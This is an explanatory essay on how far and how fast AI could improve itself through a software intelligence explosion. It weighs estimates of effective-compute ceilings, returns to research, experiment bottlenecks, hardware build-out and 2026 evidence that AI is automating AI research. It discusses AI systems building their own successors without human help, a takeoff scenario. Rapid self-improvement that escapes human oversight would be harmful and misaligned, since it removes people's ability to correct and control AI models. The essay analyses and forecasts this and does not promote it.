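Forethought measures the room for growth in effective compute, which counts a doubling of software efficiency the same as a doubling of hardware. AI could raise effective compute by writing better software, designing better chips, or making and powering more chips. The table lists the largest gain from each, in orders of magnitude.

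| Source of growth | Room | Running total | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | Better methods and data on the same chips |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 | Chips close to Landauer's bound |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 23 | Solar power on a planetary scale |
| Chip production in space | 9 | 32 | All the energy the Sun emits |

The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Better software alone could raise effective compute a trillionfold, or 12 orders of magnitude. Adding better chips would bring the total to 18 orders, and adding mass production would bring it to 23 on Earth or 32 with the whole Sun.

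The figure for chip technology shrinks to about three orders of magnitude if every logic gate has to dissipate enough energy to be reliable. Cannell's argument that brains are near the limit for conventional hardware also applies only to this row of the table.

For production on Earth, Forethought starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which it put at 0.1 to 0.3% in March 2025. That share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power could raise the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, that is a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so a 3,000-fold increase would take roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. People would object to the loss of farms and forests long before that point.

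Part of the first hundredfold increase is already under construction. The 60 gigawatts of data centres that SemiAnalysis counted in October 2026 would use about 1.7% of the world's electricity if they ran constantly. If most of that went to AI, AI's share of the world's electricity would be roughly ten times what Forethought assumed.

The billionfold increase from space is the most certain number in the table, because astronomers know the Sun's output well, but it is the least useful for the next few decades. Signals would take many minutes to cross a computer that large, as they would in Uranos, so most of the extra computation would go to running more minds rather than faster ones.

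### Testing the software figure

For its software estimate, Forethought first compares the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs while growing up with the training run of a future model it calls "GPT-6". It assumes that GPT-6 will be as large a step from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2, which puts the training run at 10^29 FLOP. If the model's operations are about as useful as the brain's, its training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than a child's learning.

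AI that matched the brain could still be improved. People spend little of their time in concentrated study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing new. Evolution designed the brain by blind search, under limits on its size and energy. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts these further gains at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses that figure. Adding the first five orders gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

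Real training runs, probably including the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have been smaller. The largest published estimate, 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, is only 2.7 orders of magnitude above the computation in a human childhood, so the total falls to about 7 to 13 orders. A run of 10^28 FLOP, about the most anyone is likely to have done so far, would give 8 to 14.

The revised range is not much more reliable than the original. If we use Carlsmith's full range for the brain, a childhood could take from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, which by itself widens the range from 7–13 to about 5–15. The comparison also treats a model as if it had learned what one person learns. GPT-6 Astra has settled open problems in mathematics, which very few people could do, yet no model can do everything that an ordinary office worker can. Nobody knows how to weigh these strengths and weaknesses against each other, so the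 gap with the brain could be larger or smaller than the ratio of FLOP suggests.

The weakest part of the paper's estimate is the gains beyond the brain. In a comment on the LessWrong version, a co-author says he got the figure by interviewing people about possible improvements and asking them to guess the size of each. He agrees with a critic that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

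*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the ceiling much lower, within about a factor of ten of human knowledge. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, compares AI to methods for sorting a list, which had their big improvement early. Quicksort, from 1959, sorts a million items tens of thousands of times faster than the simplest methods, and no later method has improved on it by nearly as much.

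Sorting is a special case. Mathematicians have proved that no sorting method based on comparing items can do much better than the best existing ones, but they have no such proof for learning. When a reader pointed out that brains learn from far less data than AI does, the author agreed that the argument about algorithms was the weakest in the post, and that "somewhere there must be huge efficiency gains". The post is more persuasive about data from the physical world, which no amount of thinking can replace.

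### Acceleration on fixed hardware

A distant ceiling allows fast progress but doesn't cause it. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. But better AI can do more of that work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the two effects, assuming that AI does all AI research and nobody adds chips.

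In their simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, all the doublings would take eight months in total, and the software would then be infinitely efficient.

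The outcome depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If r is 2, for example, doubling the total effort doubles the software twice. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the number of AI researchers has also doubled, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

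2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, this factor is 1 and every doubling takes equally long. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if r is below 1.

Software could improve a lot within a year even if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this might be similar to the recent pace of progress from software and hardware combined. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

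Estimating r requires measuring how fast software improves and how fast research effort grows. Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They give 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method used in planning and logistics) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. They raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out improvements made after training and entirely new abilities.

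*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives its own estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It found that the ranges include values both below and above 1, and that the data on both effort and results are very poor. For instance, researchers often measure effort by counting people, which treats a student and a leading expert as equal. So we can't yet tell from the evidence whether progress would fizzle out or explode.

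### How a ceiling bends the curve

Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r must fall to zero at the ceiling. How software improves before then depends on how r falls. Suppose, for example, that the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude away, or about 40 doublings, and that the first doubling takes a month. Suppose also that r starts at 2 and falls by the same amount with each doubling.

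| Doubling | r | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 | 1 month |
| 11th | 1.5 | 1.7 days |
| 21st | 1.0 | 12 hours |
| 31st | 0.5 | 11 days |
| 35th | 0.3 | 3.5 years |
| 36th | 0.25 | 28 years |

Software would be a million times more efficient after about four months and roughly ten billion times more efficient after eight. Progress would then almost stop, with efficiency at about a hundredth of the ceiling, because the last improvements would take too much work to find.

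With a ceiling of seven orders of magnitude, the low end of the revised range, the gain after a year would be about a millionfold instead of ten billionfold. But the first thousandfold gain would take 3.7 months instead of 3.5. In this example, lowering the ceiling by five orders of magnitude barely changes the first few months, which may be when people have to decide how to respond.

Progress could also stop early because parts of the software have their own ceilings. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call progress that stops this way a "growth spurt". For example, a program that keeps a chip busy half the time can at most double its speed. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation. If AI makes one a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other, training as a whole becomes only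 about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

Forecasters disagree greatly about the maximum speed. In a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, the most advanced AI speeds up AI research a millionfold. Forethought's researchers put the theoretical maximum at about a hundred times the recent pace. If software efficiency triples each year, improving it by 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years. It would take three months at a hundred times that pace and 13 minutes at a million times that pace.

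Signal delay makes thirteen minutes implausible if the AI has to be retrained along the way. With the delays that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, each update to a 100-layer model takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a training run of a million updates takes at least an hour. A hundredfold speedup would not run into this limit.

Training now takes months, which is a much bigger obstacle than the physical minimum. Eth and Davidson argue that developers can use some of each improvement to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, they can make the model ten times larger and still finish in a third of the time. Developers choose long runs partly because chips are expensive and waiting does them little harm. But during an explosion, a model that took two months to train would be out of date before it was finished. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably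 delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ability would grow more slowly, because efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also make the model larger.

### Whether AI research needs more chips

The main dispute about r is over how much AI progress depends on experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and an idea that works in theory often fails in practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models. Most of the rest went on experiments and models it never released. Historical estimates of r come from a period when the stock of chips was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from running more experiments.

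Economists describe how well one input can replace another by an elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI supplies a thousand times as much research labour while the number of experiments stays the same. Suppose also that labour accounts for a third of research spending, roughly the share that one study found for researchers' pay in the cost of training models. The standard economic formula then gives very different results, depending on the elasticity:

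| How well labour replaces experiments | Elasticity | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Infinite | 334-fold |
| Moderately | 1 | 10-fold |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| Not at all | 0 | None |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. In the 2026 paper with Cunningham, they call those results inconclusive. They suggest that companies could estimate the elasticity by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing.

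Eth and Davidson reply that the number of experiments can grow even on fixed hardware, because if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same kind. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the loop still speeds up whenever r is above 1. Without that effect, at an elasticity of 1, doubling the labour would raise research effort by only 26%, and the loop would speed up only if r were above 3.

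A lot depends on whether small experiments are enough to test new ideas. If researchers can test an idea on a model of fixed size, the test needs less computing every year as software improves. If they have to test it on a model close to the size of the best one, each test will keep using much of the available computing, because developers also use the efficiency gains to train better models. Some evidence suggests that small tests can be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation.

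AI researchers might also waste fewer experiments. They could catch errors in the code before a run starts, stop the run as soon as the answer is clear, and compare every result with all the earlier ones. They could work more on methods that need little computing, such as giving a finished model better tools. Eth and Davidson think these workarounds would reduce the problem but not remove it, and they lower their estimate of r on fixed hardware to between 0.5 and 2.

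A related worry is that new methods may only pay off on larger machines. As Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from designs whose advantage grows with the amount of training. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show what an extreme version would mean. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, let capability be

C = min(A, T) × T

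Better algorithms raise C only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T², and further discoveries don't help until someone builds more chips. In that case, most of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude for software would be out of reach on present hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues give another possible reason for the pattern. Researchers knew that bigger machines were coming, so they had little reason to look for methods that worked best on small ones. If that is why they found so few, AI researchers stuck with fixed hardware might find many more. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because computing power never stopped growing for long enough to see what researchers would do without that growth.

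### Factories and power plants

An intelligence explosion that needs more hardware has to wait for people or robots to build that hardware. Expanding chip production 300,000-fold using Earth's sunlight would take about 18 doublings. American manufacturing's annual output is worth about half as much as its factories and equipment. If all of that output went into building more factories and equipment, they would double in about two years, and 18 doublings would take about 36 years. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in about six years.

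AI could shorten these times by running factories better and eventually by replacing their workers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. He finds that the system could double in a matter of weeks. At three weeks per doubling, 18 doublings would take about a year. But his estimate covers only solar power, and an advanced chip factory is far more complicated than a solar panel.

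Some writers base their estimates on animals instead. Fruit flies can double in number within days, so a machine that copied itself that quickly would break no law of physics. Epoch AI considers the comparison weak evidence about AI. Flies don't have to make equipment such as microscopes to reproduce, whereas making chips requires a long supply chain. That is a good reason to expect hardware to grow much more slowly than software at first.

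Epoch AI also questions whether thinking alone can produce new physical technology quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the forecast based on biological anchors, thinks a large population of superhuman AIs might develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. But it doubts that such technologies would follow as quickly, because almost nobody has worked out how hard they are to build.

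Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, assuming a certain number of AI workers with stated abilities, and estimating how long they would need to build it. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build it in a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could too. If the experts couldn't, the exercise would at least show what extra ability matters. Epoch AI accepts that a superintelligence might find a route nobody had thought of.

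Epoch AI defends this kind of forecasting with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. As in that case, theory can establish what is possible long before anyone builds it. Much of the work can still remain once the theory is right, although AI engineers would have far better tools than rocket builders had in 1903.

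Local opposition adds to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected. A more intelligent AI might design a better data centre, but county planning boards would still decide whether to approve it.

### Evidence from 2026

AI now does a substantial share of AI research. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the average Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing that runs AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in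 six months.

None of these numbers measures progress in AI directly. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and the hundredfold growth may have started from almost nothing. AI systems also do much better at some research tasks than others. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to improve a program's performance, but they often fail to find the cause of a complicated bug.

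Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. From past models, they estimate that each extra point takes about 15% more effective compute. They put r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. A 15% improvement in software then takes about 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive, each improvement raises productivity enough to produce the next, and progress accelerates without more chips or people.

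To see whether it does, they compare two Claude models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Even that is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is based on people's own impressions and covers only part of research. A broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% per point.

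The 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the rate would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has probably been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold depends on r. One estimate in the paper has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the 9% average would already exceed it. But if companies are now adding AI labour as quickly as OpenAI's figure suggests, research effort may be growing much more than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. The paper's conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is therefore only a reasonable best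 guess.

Better AI models bring in revenue and investment, which buy more chips to train still better models. This wider loop could speed up AI even if software alone could not, but it depends on factories and power plants. It also makes a software explosion harder to recognise, because ability would rise quickly either way.

In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters chosen for their good records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, because AIs could build their successors without any help even if each one took longer to build than the last.

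An acceleration might also be narrow. The loop needs AI to be good at improving AI, but not at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration is more likely in fields where a machine can check its own answers, such as programming and mathematics, with slower progress elsewhere. A narrow system might discover a way of learning from much less data, and the acceleration would then spread to other fields.
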